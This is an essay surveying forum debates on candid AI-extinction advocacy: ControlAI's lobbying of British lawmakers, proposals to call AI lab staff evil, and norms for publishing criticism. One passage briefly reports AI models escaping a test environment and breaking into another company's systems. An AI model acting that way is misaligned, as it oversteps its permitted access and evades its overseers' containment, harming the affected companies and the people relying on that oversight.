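Gabriel Alfour can cite a much larger trial of candour than Soares, who supported his advice with a private dinner and some book endorsements. Since December 2024, staff at the campaign group ControlAI have been telling British lawmakers that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and asking them to publicly support binding regulation. Alfour came up with the strategy, and Connor Leahy now directs the group's work in the United States. Alfour and Leahy, who accused others of cowardice in 2023, are therefore describing their own trial when they say that candour works.

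### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out a strategy in two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone who matters in a democracy, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a position. ControlAI's own policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running a system, that it would not use forbidden abilities such as hacking or automated AI research. Anyone can follow the plan without joining ControlAI. ControlAI's *How to Help* advises American readers to contact public officials, make the case for regulation and offer them the group's policy brief.

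In Britain, ControlAI's staff started with no parliamentary contacts and sent cold emails. They explained superintelligence and the risk of extinction to the lawmakers who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and, finally, to act in Parliament. Alfour says this last stage takes a lot of work, because most representatives can do little alone and each needs a suitable task. As evidence, he most often shares the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, although he thinks that it is getting old and that its signatories have become less explicit.

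Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's statement note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They therefore want Britain to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

The statement is milder than the briefing. A signatory acknowledges that experts fear extinction but does not have to say that she fears it too. She does not ask for a ban, and she supports regulation that the government had already promised. ControlAI is open about asking for less than it wants, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many lawmakers support its main policy.

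### The "Spectre"

Alfour reported in a February 2026 LessWrong post that ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign. He also credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

In his account, a campaign has to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them and help them act. He believes most AI policy groups worry about respectability and the Overton window because they think persuasion is the obstacle. In his experience, persuasion is the easiest stage, since people already care about staying alive. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. He says many experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some suggested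 discussing "downside risks" or current issues instead. He did not name these experts, so readers cannot check what they advised.

Alfour then asked why so few groups had tried the direct approach. He blamed "the Spectre", his name for what he sees as the community's decade-long habit of inventing respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. A researcher can join a lab's safety team or test the labs' models from outside. A policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to officials, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Alfour accepts that each choice is defensible by itself, but thinks that together they delayed the warning by ten years. He attributes the pattern to fear, a taste for overly clever plans, and close ties to AI companies. When he was raising money for ControlAI, people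 often asked him why he didn't do something less problematic.

He expected readers to object that the results might apply only to Britain and that signing a statement isn't regulation. He called these fair questions but asked readers to consider why they had thought of them first. This makes it difficult to disagree with him. People looking for an excuse would ask those questions, but so would anyone who wanted to know whether the campaign worked.

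One commenter held back for different reasons. He found the arguments for doom quite solid, but so many people considered them absurd that he wondered whether his own perspective was skewed. He was also growing more suspicious of governments, and every way he could think of to stop AI required controls on hardware, software and possibly private life. He did not work on AI, so a career at a lab cannot explain his reluctance.

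### Thirty-five members of the House of Commons

The post's most persistent critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, about 5 per cent of the chamber's 650 members. The others sat in the House of Lords, which has much less power, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He searched online for what five of the 35 had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments on subjects like deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. He doubted that any member of the Commons counted an AI takeover among their five most important issues.

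For comparison, he found a motion on AI chatbots, dated 3 February 2026, that 33 MPs signed. Its sponsors wanted the government to restrict chatbots that might harm children or vulnerable adults, and did not mention superintelligence. He concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general, and that collecting 35 names for a statement against it is neither very hard nor very important. He was also unimpressed by the two Lords debates, because he understood that peers debate five to ten subjects every working day.

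The chatbot motion is good evidence against the claim that ControlAI's method is unusually powerful. But it also supports Alfour's case, because protecting children from chatbots is a safe cause for a politician, and the experts had supposedly told him that extinction was not. If a statement that mentions extinction attracts about as many MPs as the chatbot motion, the subject is less risky for politicians than those experts thought.

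Alfour replied that he had written the post to show that people avoided talking about extinction and that their excuse was wrong, not to report on impact. He thought many people believed they had a moral duty to be honest, but that warnings that honesty would fail had frightened them out of acting on it. His critic answered that Alfour had gone much further by criticising people who work on testing models or support the British government's AI Security Institute, and so needed to show that his method worked better than theirs.

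A lawmaker who signs a warning about superintelligence may still be unwilling to spend time on the subject or vote against her party over it. Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. He thought information might be enough to bring about the first kind, but that the second would require persuading people of the whole worldview. Alfour replied that he wanted a sequence of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

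ControlAI could measure what its briefings add by choosing half of the remaining MPs at random, trying to brief them this year and leaving the rest until next year. It could then compare how often the two groups raised superintelligence in Parliament. Testing candour itself would take a second experiment, in which staff told one group about extinction and a similar group about another risk, such as cyberattacks, and asked both to support the same bill. ControlAI's published figures come from neither kind of test, so they cannot show whether a more discreet campaign would have done worse.

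### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They disclosed this and invited criticism. Their figures come from ControlAI's reports, website and staff.

By 5 May 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons. Of the lawmakers who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, 48.5 per cent signed afterwards, compared with a little over one in three in the first three months. This rate would probably fall if staff briefed every lawmaker, because a politician who agrees to a meeting about AI risk is probably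 more receptive than one who ignores the email.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient. It had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. That total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, however. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering result:

| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
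|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 | 10–20 |

These figures are a little unfair to ControlAI, whose staff also spent time recruiting peers and devolved members. It also had a harder start than the People's Pledge, which Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch, when most of the public already wanted a referendum. Before ControlAI's campaign, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Matching Zero Hour's pace on such an unfamiliar subject is respectable, though not obviously a triumph for the method.

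The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, but ControlAI has not yet changed the law. Its staff mostly brief backbenchers, who do not run departments. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, but they decide which bills the government supports.

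### What lawmakers did next

Some lawmakers were more outspoken than the statement required. In the Lords on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to "publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for Britain to lead the way to a moratorium (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*).

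Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed the statement, has done the most. In December 2025 he argued for regulation to Labour supporters in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). In March 2026 he drafted an amendment to a government cyber security bill with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would have allowed a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, which TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes as a last resort.

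On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence altogether. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that could seriously damage British security by evading or overpowering the authorities. The definition does not mention extinction. Sobel also stresses national security in his own articles. ControlAI prides itself on naming extinction, and its website makes that fear clear, but it chose more familiar terms for the bill.

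Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Their letter is much better evidence of conviction than the original statement, because they asked for a ban that the government opposed.

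It is harder to say how much of this ControlAI caused. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic then disclosed similar incidents. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, attributed the sudden attention partly to events, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (Miotti) that an Anthropic engineer's resignation had woken lawmakers up. The earlier briefings may still have mattered a great deal, because ControlAI already had a draft law and an MP willing to introduce it when the news broke.

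The government has moved less than Parliament. In a written answer in December 2025, a minister said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). But the government declined to support Sobel's ban, although it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It also rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel's bill is scheduled for a second reading on 13 November 2026, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

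ControlAI has used the same approach abroad. According to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026), which Miotti posted as Andrea, the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across all its countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In Canada, where it has one staff member, Miotti credited the group's work for a series of parliamentary hearings at which Miotti, Leahy and several allies gave evidence. By May, the Canadian staffer had met about 100 lawmakers, and the American team had briefed 18 members of Congress. These figures show that politicians outside Britain will also accept a meeting about extinction, but it is not yet clear what they will do about it.

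In September, American lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ControlAI had shared a different draft with congressional offices, so the bills cannot simply be credited to its briefings.

### The deepfakes campaign

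ControlAI did not always focus on extinction. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) lists earlier work on the Bletchley Park AI summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people). Alfour wrote that these short campaigns had helped ControlAI get started financially. The campaigns mentioned extinction among many other things, and he presented them as his own experience of the Spectre.

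Habryka thought the deepfakes campaign was misleading. In comments on Alfour's February post, he said that ControlAI had made deepfakes seem a much bigger problem than they were, with cherry-picked statistics and hardly any argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. He said he would be surprised if its staff thought deepfakes were so terrible, and suspected that they mainly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it substantially because of deepfakes would clearly not be worthwhile.

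Alfour replied that Habryka had looked at a page for the general public, which naturally was not "written in LessWrong English", and that the full arguments were in a separate report. He restated the page's claims more carefully, saying that deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, that people can use them to make pornography of someone without consent, and that even a person who posts little online is vulnerable. He asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI considered the problem, and which words on the page exaggerated it. He also invited Habryka to explain why regulation would not be worthwhile, but said he did not much care about having made Habryka feel bad online.

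These are reasonable answers to the charge of exaggeration, since simple language is not dishonest. But Alfour did not say whether ControlAI had campaigned on deepfakes in order to slow AI down. That question matters more under his broad definition of lying, because a listener could learn only true facts about deepfakes and still be wrong about why the group was raising them. Habryka offered no proof of the motive, and Alfour's first critic was simply glad that ControlAI had moved on from deepfakes.

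### Admirers who wanted more diplomacy

The results impressed several readers, including the head of the French centre CeSIA. One reader, who had considered this kind of lobbying a last desperate hope, now thought it was less of a long shot. Another asked how many signatures each unit of effort produced, and whether ten times the staff could win over a majority of the Commons.

Some of the admirers still disliked how Alfour wrote about everyone else. One reader credited him with making a bet and getting reasonable results, but rejected the idea that all other work was avoidance. The reader thought a good physicist should probably study the inner workings of AI models, while people who speak well should talk to politicians, and argued that without the technical research, labs could tell those politicians that nobody had yet looked hard for the danger. Lake's speech, for example, relied heavily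 on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, which is one of the kinds of work Alfour had listed as a distraction.

Alfour was no gentler in the comments. He accused his first critic of errors of "basic reading comprehension" and said the critic had probably been "triggered". Another reader reminded Alfour that this critic and Habryka were his allies.

One supporter considered 112 signatures a very big achievement but thought Alfour could have been more diplomatic, especially since he had once fallen into the same habit. The supporter suggested telling other groups how much they could improve by learning from ControlAI, instead of describing how they wasted money. He also admitted that LessWrong readers sometimes ignore diplomatic posts, while blunt ones can attract hostility and unproductive arguments.

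## Whether to call people who work at AI labs evil

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, agreed with Soares's advice to speak plainly about the danger of AI. But in a comment under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argued that people who fear AI should also have the courage to call the industry's leaders, employees, investors and defenders evil.

### Miller's case for stigma

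Miller's main argument is that ordinary people make moral judgments about other people, not about impersonal forces. Forum writers often blame the AI race on such forces, for example competition that no company can escape alone. A parent who sees someone threaten her children denounces him and asks others to help stop him. If she did neither, her neighbours would assume there had been no threat. In the same way, someone who says the labs are risking every child's life but will not condemn their staff sounds as if she does not believe it.

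He thinks campaigners hold back because they see lab employees as part of their own tribe, and often as friends or housemates. He would make no exception for the labs' safety researchers, whom he accuses of safety-washing (making risky development look responsible). He wants all of them to feel intense shame and exclusion, but thinks they could later redeem themselves by leaving, telling the public what they had seen, and joining the fight against superintelligence.

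Miller had already described how a stigma could work in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), his entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. He took no position there on whether a backlash would be good, but thought it could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He expected researchers to be sensitive to disapproval because they were used to prestige, and to leave the field if it lost them friends or marriages, since they could easily find work in gaming or cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI as some avoid tobacco and weapons, and a stigmatised lab would taint a parent company such as Google. Banks, lawyers and even caterers might refuse to work with the labs.

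Miller argued that the stigma would also make a ban easier to pass and enforce. He pointed out that governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the First World War, and human cloning once it became stigmatised in the 1990s, because the public already thought them outrageous. In the 2025 thread he added that police and soldiers would have to use force against rich and determined developers, and he doubted they would do it unless they thought the law was righteous.

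The essay fits awkwardly with a campaign for candour. Miller expected the public to turn against AI mainly over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent crime, none of which is his reason for calling lab staff evil. A backlash over sexbots might slow the labs down, but it would rest on the kind of substitute concern that Soares warned against. Miller rejected violence as counterproductive, yet he also imagined a stigma so strong that police might find researchers too disgusting to protect. It is hard to see how anyone would keep such a stigma peaceful. One commenter hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for decades without anyone getting hurt. Another, havequick, replied that nobody could control it that precisely.

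### Evil deeds and evil people

TsviBT, a LessWrong writer, agreed with Miller that this was a moral and political conflict, and was willing to apply the word "evil" to the community of researchers who make AI more capable. But he thought Miller was wrong to apply it to everyone in that community. He cited a passage of the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of hooligans who torment him, and his wife, Berurya, objects that the psalm he relies on asks for an end to sins, not sinners. Among individuals, TsviBT reserved the word for a few prominent figures, including anyone who would endorse human extinction after thinking it over. He thought a rising young researcher at a lab was doing something evil but was not necessarily an evil person.

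He also had a practical reason. People usually change their minds about an employer gradually, and calling someone evil makes each step harder. It also makes it harder for groups to negotiate. He accepted that escalation is sometimes necessary, but thought a more complicated position took more courage to hold.

Miller answered that he was polarising people on purpose. He argued that AI developers and safety experts had talked for a decade, and well-meaning effective altruists had joined the labs to make them safer, but the labs' progress still outpaced safety research. He also thought the labs paid people so much that they ignored their own qualms, which made the wrong personal. He concluded that campaigners should pick the fight while they still had some leverage. He may be right that friendly persuasion failed, but that is not evidence that condemnation would work.

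Ben Pace, another commenter, judged lab workers' actions more harshly than TsviBT had. He wrote that most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in human history and are morally responsible for it. Miller thought this was his own view in gentler words. Pace disagreed, because he took "evil" to describe how someone would behave in almost any setting. He thought the word might fit Sam Bankman-Fried, whom he expected to keep doing enormous damage if released, but he doubted that most lab staff were like that. He also worried about being wrong, because he thought anyone who mistakenly persuades others to shun a person has harmed that person and owes them more than an apology.

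People can refuse to call lab staff evil without being lenient towards them. One commenter who drew the same distinction thought an international body such as the United Nations could reasonably try to imprison nearly everyone at the big AI companies, and remarked that most people in prison are not evil. Another thought that saying staff were "most likely committing a great atrocity" was blunter than a euphemism and more accurate than "evil".

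Pace can also answer Miller's charge of insincerity. If candour means saying what you believe, Pace was candid. He did not believe that most lab employees were evil, so calling them evil would have been a lie under even the narrowest definition. He showed that he meant what he said by protesting outside the companies, once with his mother. Miller has a stronger case against someone who privately considers lab staff evil but calls them misguided to avoid social awkwardness.

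Soares, who moderated the comments on his own post, drew much the same boundary. He considered it on topic to ask whether someone lacks courage if they believe racing to superintelligence is evil but avoid the word out of social discomfort. He considered it a tangent to ask whether someone who wants the same outcomes as you is evil for contributing to a project that will do great harm, when they disagree about the consequences or are trying to make the project less bad. Simply asking whether people at AI companies are evil was, he wrote, "sliding into the controversy attractor", and he encouraged commenters to resist it. LessWrong's moderators were considering a tool for moving discussions elsewhere, and Soares said he might use it on the tangents.

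This was a sensible way to keep the thread on topic, but the question he called a tangent, whether the moral judgment is correct, is the one that divides Miller from his critics. Almost everyone would agree that a person who hides a moral judgment out of embarrassment lacks courage.

### Sincere disagreement and negligence

Drake Thomas works at Anthropic on making its models more capable. He believes that this reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but sees about a 25 per cent chance that it is immensely harmful and "a horrible mistake". He thought that people could end the world without being evil, and that most lab employees were somewhere between unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. He thought calling them evil would not help predict their actions and would sound disingenuous to anybody who had met them.

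Thomas would instead blame particular acts, such as companies going back on commitments, people taking jobs that violate principles they have previously expressed, and people making cowardly statements to win favour. He argued that taking a job at a lab is usually not such an act, because the people who do so don't expect it to cause the harm that critics expect. He compared them to people who promoted communism in the late 19th century, whom he did not consider unusually evil. But he thought it was probably somewhat wrong to take most roles at OpenAI and Meta AI, even for someone sceptical about extinction, though he saw this as "ethical mediocrity" and not a complete lack of ethics.

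A commenter replied that people can still be responsible for consequences they did not know about. The commenter argued that someone who helps elect a politician they believe is principled bears some responsibility for cleaning up if he causes thousands of deaths, as does someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam. The commenter also gave legal examples from an AI model, such as a manufacturer that has to pay for harm from its product even though it followed every safety procedure. These are less useful, because the law can make someone pay for damage without deciding that they behaved badly.

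Negligence is a better comparison. A negligent person takes a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed and avoided, but does not intend harm. Thomas said critics could reasonably accuse people at major labs of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. He objected to "evil" because it suggested these people intended the bad outcome.

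An engineer who has heard that her work might help to kill everyone, and has never spent a weekend finding out why people think so, is negligent even if she sincerely believes it is safe. The charge of negligence fits Thomas less well, because he has thought about the risk and put a number on it. It doesn't obviously fit Joe Carlsmith either, who worried about catastrophic risks from AI for years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said his basic reason was that he believed working there might be the best way for him to help.

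For people like them, the harder question is whether they may take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 25 per cent chance of disaster if the patient would probably die without it and has agreed to it. Thomas could argue that the first condition holds, because other companies will build dangerous AI whether or not Anthropic does, but he cannot claim that everyone else has agreed to the risk. Remmelt, a commenter on Miller's 2023 essay, made this complaint about the AI safety community's early support for the labs, writing that "the rest of the world did not consent" to it.

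Miller accused Thomas of special pleading. Thomas had said that working at a tobacco company takes a worse moral character than working at an AI lab. Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought lab workers felt superior only because campaigners had spent decades stigmatising tobacco and had not yet done the same to AI. He added that lab workers have heard the arguments and that their chief executives have acknowledged the danger.

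Thomas agreed that a typical lab job has worse expected consequences than a tobacco job, and that working at a lab would be the worse moral failure for anyone who shared Miller's beliefs. But he thought most lab employees did not share them. Miller is right that few can claim complete ignorance. Still, an employee can accept that AI might cause extinction and deny that her own job makes this more likely, and the chief executives' warnings do not settle whether it does. Another commenter held that people who seek power have a special duty to use it well, so lab employees are not excused just because most people would have reasoned as carelessly as they did.

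People can also agree about the danger but disagree about what matters. Habryka explained how someone who cared only about people alive today might want to build AGI quickly, in the hope that it would cure ageing before they died. Such a person might refuse to slow down unless each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Habryka noted that a policy of accepting a 1 per cent risk every year would more likely than not end in extinction within a century:

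1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

He considered it unreasonable not to care about future people, and was only showing how much depends on whether one does. Another participant thought that even without caring about them, it would probably make sense to delay wildly superhuman AI for about ten years. Miller asked why anyone who wanted longer lives would not spend the money directly on medical research. Habryka guessed that AI would still work better, because extra money rarely buys medical progress on demand.

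If negligence is the right charge, the usual penalty comes too late. One reader mocked Miller's proposal by offering a list of enemies to ostracise, and someone replied that society already ostracises people whose criminal negligence has catastrophic results. In a third comment, someone pointed out that after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or prosecute. In other fields, the law punishes people for endangering others before anyone is hurt, and Miller's 2023 essay suggested using laws against reckless endangerment on AGI research. Those laws apply to conduct, so a prosecutor would not need to show that an engineer was a bad person.

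### Vegans, smokers and bomb makers

A commenter called Knight thought moral stigma works only on people who cannot ignore it. He argued that a meat eater might listen to a kind vegetarian who explains how she gave up meat, but will ignore a militant one who calls him a murderer. Stigma also did not stop the scientists who built nuclear weapons. Colleagues did ostracise Edward Teller, who pushed for ever larger bombs, but Knight said this was because Teller's testimony had helped to strip Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance.

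Miller replied that stigma had been central to almost every successful moral movement. Campaigners stigmatised slavery, experiments on live animals, misogyny and homophobia, and later landmines and chemical and biological weapons. These examples moved Knight from thinking the idea was bad to thinking it was complicated.

The list contains only successes, so it cannot show how often movements condemned their opponents and failed. It also consists mostly of practices and weapons rather than people. TsviBT could support a campaign to make superintelligence as disreputable as nerve gas, because condemning nerve gas does not require judging the character of individual chemists. Miller's point about enforcement has the same limit, since a police officer who shuts down an illegal data centre needs to think that running it is seriously wrong, but not that everyone inside is wicked.

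Knight's remaining objection was that movements could treat their opponents as vile only after most people already agreed with them. Condemning someone starts what he called a "moral-duel", which forces onlookers to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad guy. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, meat eaters might lose that duel, but a movement with 1 per cent support would probably lose it and waste credibility it needed to grow.

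Which of these situations AI campaigners are in depends on what they ask people to agree with. Someone in the thread cited a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12 per cent disagreed. Miller inferred that the majority was already on his side but did not know it, so campaigners mainly had to tell people how many others agreed. But many people who want the risk reduced would not call an engineer at Anthropic evil. Even Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI labs, signed a statement with the same wording.

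Richard, another commenter, had the opposite complaint and called Miller's proposal a "self-indulgent, impotent fantasy". He wrote that everyone agrees hurting children is bad, but that people disagree about whether AI is a threat, and shouting at the other side will not change their minds. Miller cited the many scientists and executives who had signed the extinction statement. Richard answered that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had started a superintelligence lab without mentioning the danger.

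The comparison with veganism was poor, for a reason that helps Miller's argument. Another reader noted that nearly everyone eats meat, so a campaigner who calls factory farming murder accuses almost her whole audience. Very few people build AI, so a campaigner who condemns them asks nothing of her audience, and polls suggested that the public already distrusts the companies' chief executives.

Knight accepted this and looked for closer parallels in campaigns against tobacco, fossil fuels, and nuclear and autonomous weapons. As far as he knew, those campaigners had attacked companies, executives and politicians, but hardly ever researchers. He concluded that a campaign against researchers was largely untested, and preferred to target the heads of the labs, who have less moral standing to lose. He recalled Constance Lytton, a campaigner for women's votes, who described the policemen and prison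 guards she faced as good people and blamed their leaders. These comparisons are weak evidence of what would happen if campaigners followed Miller's advice, but they do suggest criticising the labs' leaders first.

### Whether staff would leave or stop listening

Boaz Barak works at OpenAI on alignment, making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote in the thread that he was one of the people it was supposed to deter and that he doubted it would work. The discussion had turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised much of the Holocaust, and whether a good husband and father could also be evil. Barak, who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent and said he would not look forward to dealing with people who made it, whether or not they boycotted him. He was surprised that Soares had let the discussion stand. He also argued that radicals often delay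 the causes they support, even when later generations think they were right.

Habryka wrote that if his beliefs about AI were even roughly correct, people at the labs were committing the greatest atrocity in history, and that Barak could surely see how a sane person might think so. The people he respected at the labs all treated their jobs as a momentous responsibility in which a mistake could do unprecedented harm, and he wished Barak would do the same. Barak edited his first comment to make it less sarcastic, then replied that he took the risk very seriously, which was why he worked on alignment, and that he was happy to talk to people who disagreed.

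Miller objected to the word "radical". He said he rated the danger about as highly as the heads of the major labs did, and that gambling everyone's children on the promise of a utopia was the radical position.

Pace explained that he and others had brought up Eichmann to work out what "evil" means. He then noticed that one commenter had slipped in a real comparison with lab staff, and said people should make such attacks openly so that the target can answer. The commenter, who was also Jewish, stood by the comparison. Another commenter suggested Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe despite evidence against it, and Teller, who in that commenter's view was simply fascinated by the engineering. Both men resemble lab researchers more closely than Eichmann does, and comparing researchers to them doesn't imply that anyone wants people dead.

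Barak's reaction is only one case, and a person under attack has a reason to say that the attack will fail. Still, he was reading the forum, had pre-ordered Soares's book and was willing to argue. A stigma from the AI safety community will hurt people like him more than colleagues who have never heard of LessWrong. If it drives anyone out, the employees who worry most about the danger may leave first. Anyone who believes that safety teams do some good should mind losing them, though Miller would not, since he thinks their presence makes the labs look responsible.

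Stigma might have more effect on people who have not yet taken a job at a lab, because they have less to give up and many of them ask for advice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do good, answers "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, security and policy jobs at the labs are among the most valuable anywhere. But it says the great majority of lab jobs mainly speed up the arrival of powerful AI, and it endorses a rule of thumb against taking those jobs, with exceptions. One possible exception is helping an unusually responsible company stay ahead of careless ones, which is roughly how Thomas would defend his job.

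The guide also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. The company presumably chose you because it expected you to do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. It is also common sense that you should not do something harmful just because others would. The guide warns that colleagues can gradually change your mind for bad reasons, and that pay which rises the longer you stay can become "golden handcuffs". These warnings support a milder version of Miller's claim that the labs buy people's consciences, in which people need not be evil, only slower to leave than they had planned.

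In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that 80,000 Hours had revised the guide because events over the previous year had made the organisation more worried about these jobs. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, an EA Forum post, went further. It objected to OpenAI's adversarial use of non-disclosure agreements and argued that effective altruists should be less optimistic about working at large AI companies, even in safety roles. In September 2026 the guide's answer was still "it's complicated". The main change that year, announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), was that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because rapid progress in AI had made work on it seem far more important.

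Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, the best-known departure of 2026, had no obvious connection to stigma. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that it would as the pressure grew. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he recalled in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

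Coxon condemned what the companies were doing without calling his former colleagues evil. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence whose mind they did not understand. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment research, did not resign, but he replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

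## Rules for publishing criticism of an organisation

Even a critic who would never call a lab's staff evil may want to tell the public that the lab has broken its word. Much of this criticism appears on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where critics are largely free to publish it. But readers also judge how the critic went about it, and arguments over whether she gave fair warning, had enough proof or wrote too harshly can distract from a good case.

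### Warning the organisation first

The argument about warning organisations before criticising them goes back at least to January 2017, when the blogger Sarah Constantin published "EA Has A Lying Problem". She quoted several effective altruists and concluded that their movement did not value honesty enough. One was Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had advised critics to talk to an organisation before attacking it in public. Constantin took this to mean that he cared more about growth than about finding mistakes. Todd replied that memorable but false criticism had destroyed organisations, and that critics should talk to the organisation to check their facts, not to ask for permission.

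Constantin then apologised for putting words in his mouth and admitted that nothing she had quoted was a lie. She still rejected his advice. She compared a blogger who relies on an organisation's leaders to a political reporter who gets nearly all his stories from the White House.

Constantin's post did some good despite the exaggeration. She had also criticised Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, for its estimates of what leafleting achieves. In the comments on *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, a response to Constantin, a representative of the group denied any intent to deceive but admitted that it had not made its uncertainty clear enough. The group added a longer disclaimer, removed an online calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare, and updated its public list of mistakes. In the same discussion, one commenter said he had criticisms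 of effective altruism that he would probably never publish, because he would have to soften them or spend too long on them to avoid unacceptable social consequences. Someone replied that the same was true of at least a dozen people.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the movement, made the fullest case for advance notice in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023). He wanted more public criticism, but thought critics should normally show the organisation a draft about a week before publishing. They would not have to change anything or debate the draft in private. Without notice, the organisation's staff must either drop other work, perhaps over a weekend, or reply after many readers have already come to think less of them and moved on. With notice, they can post a reply at the same time as the criticism. Kaufman accepted that surprise gives a critic a tactical advantage, but said people in the same community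 should be trying to find the truth together, not win a fight.

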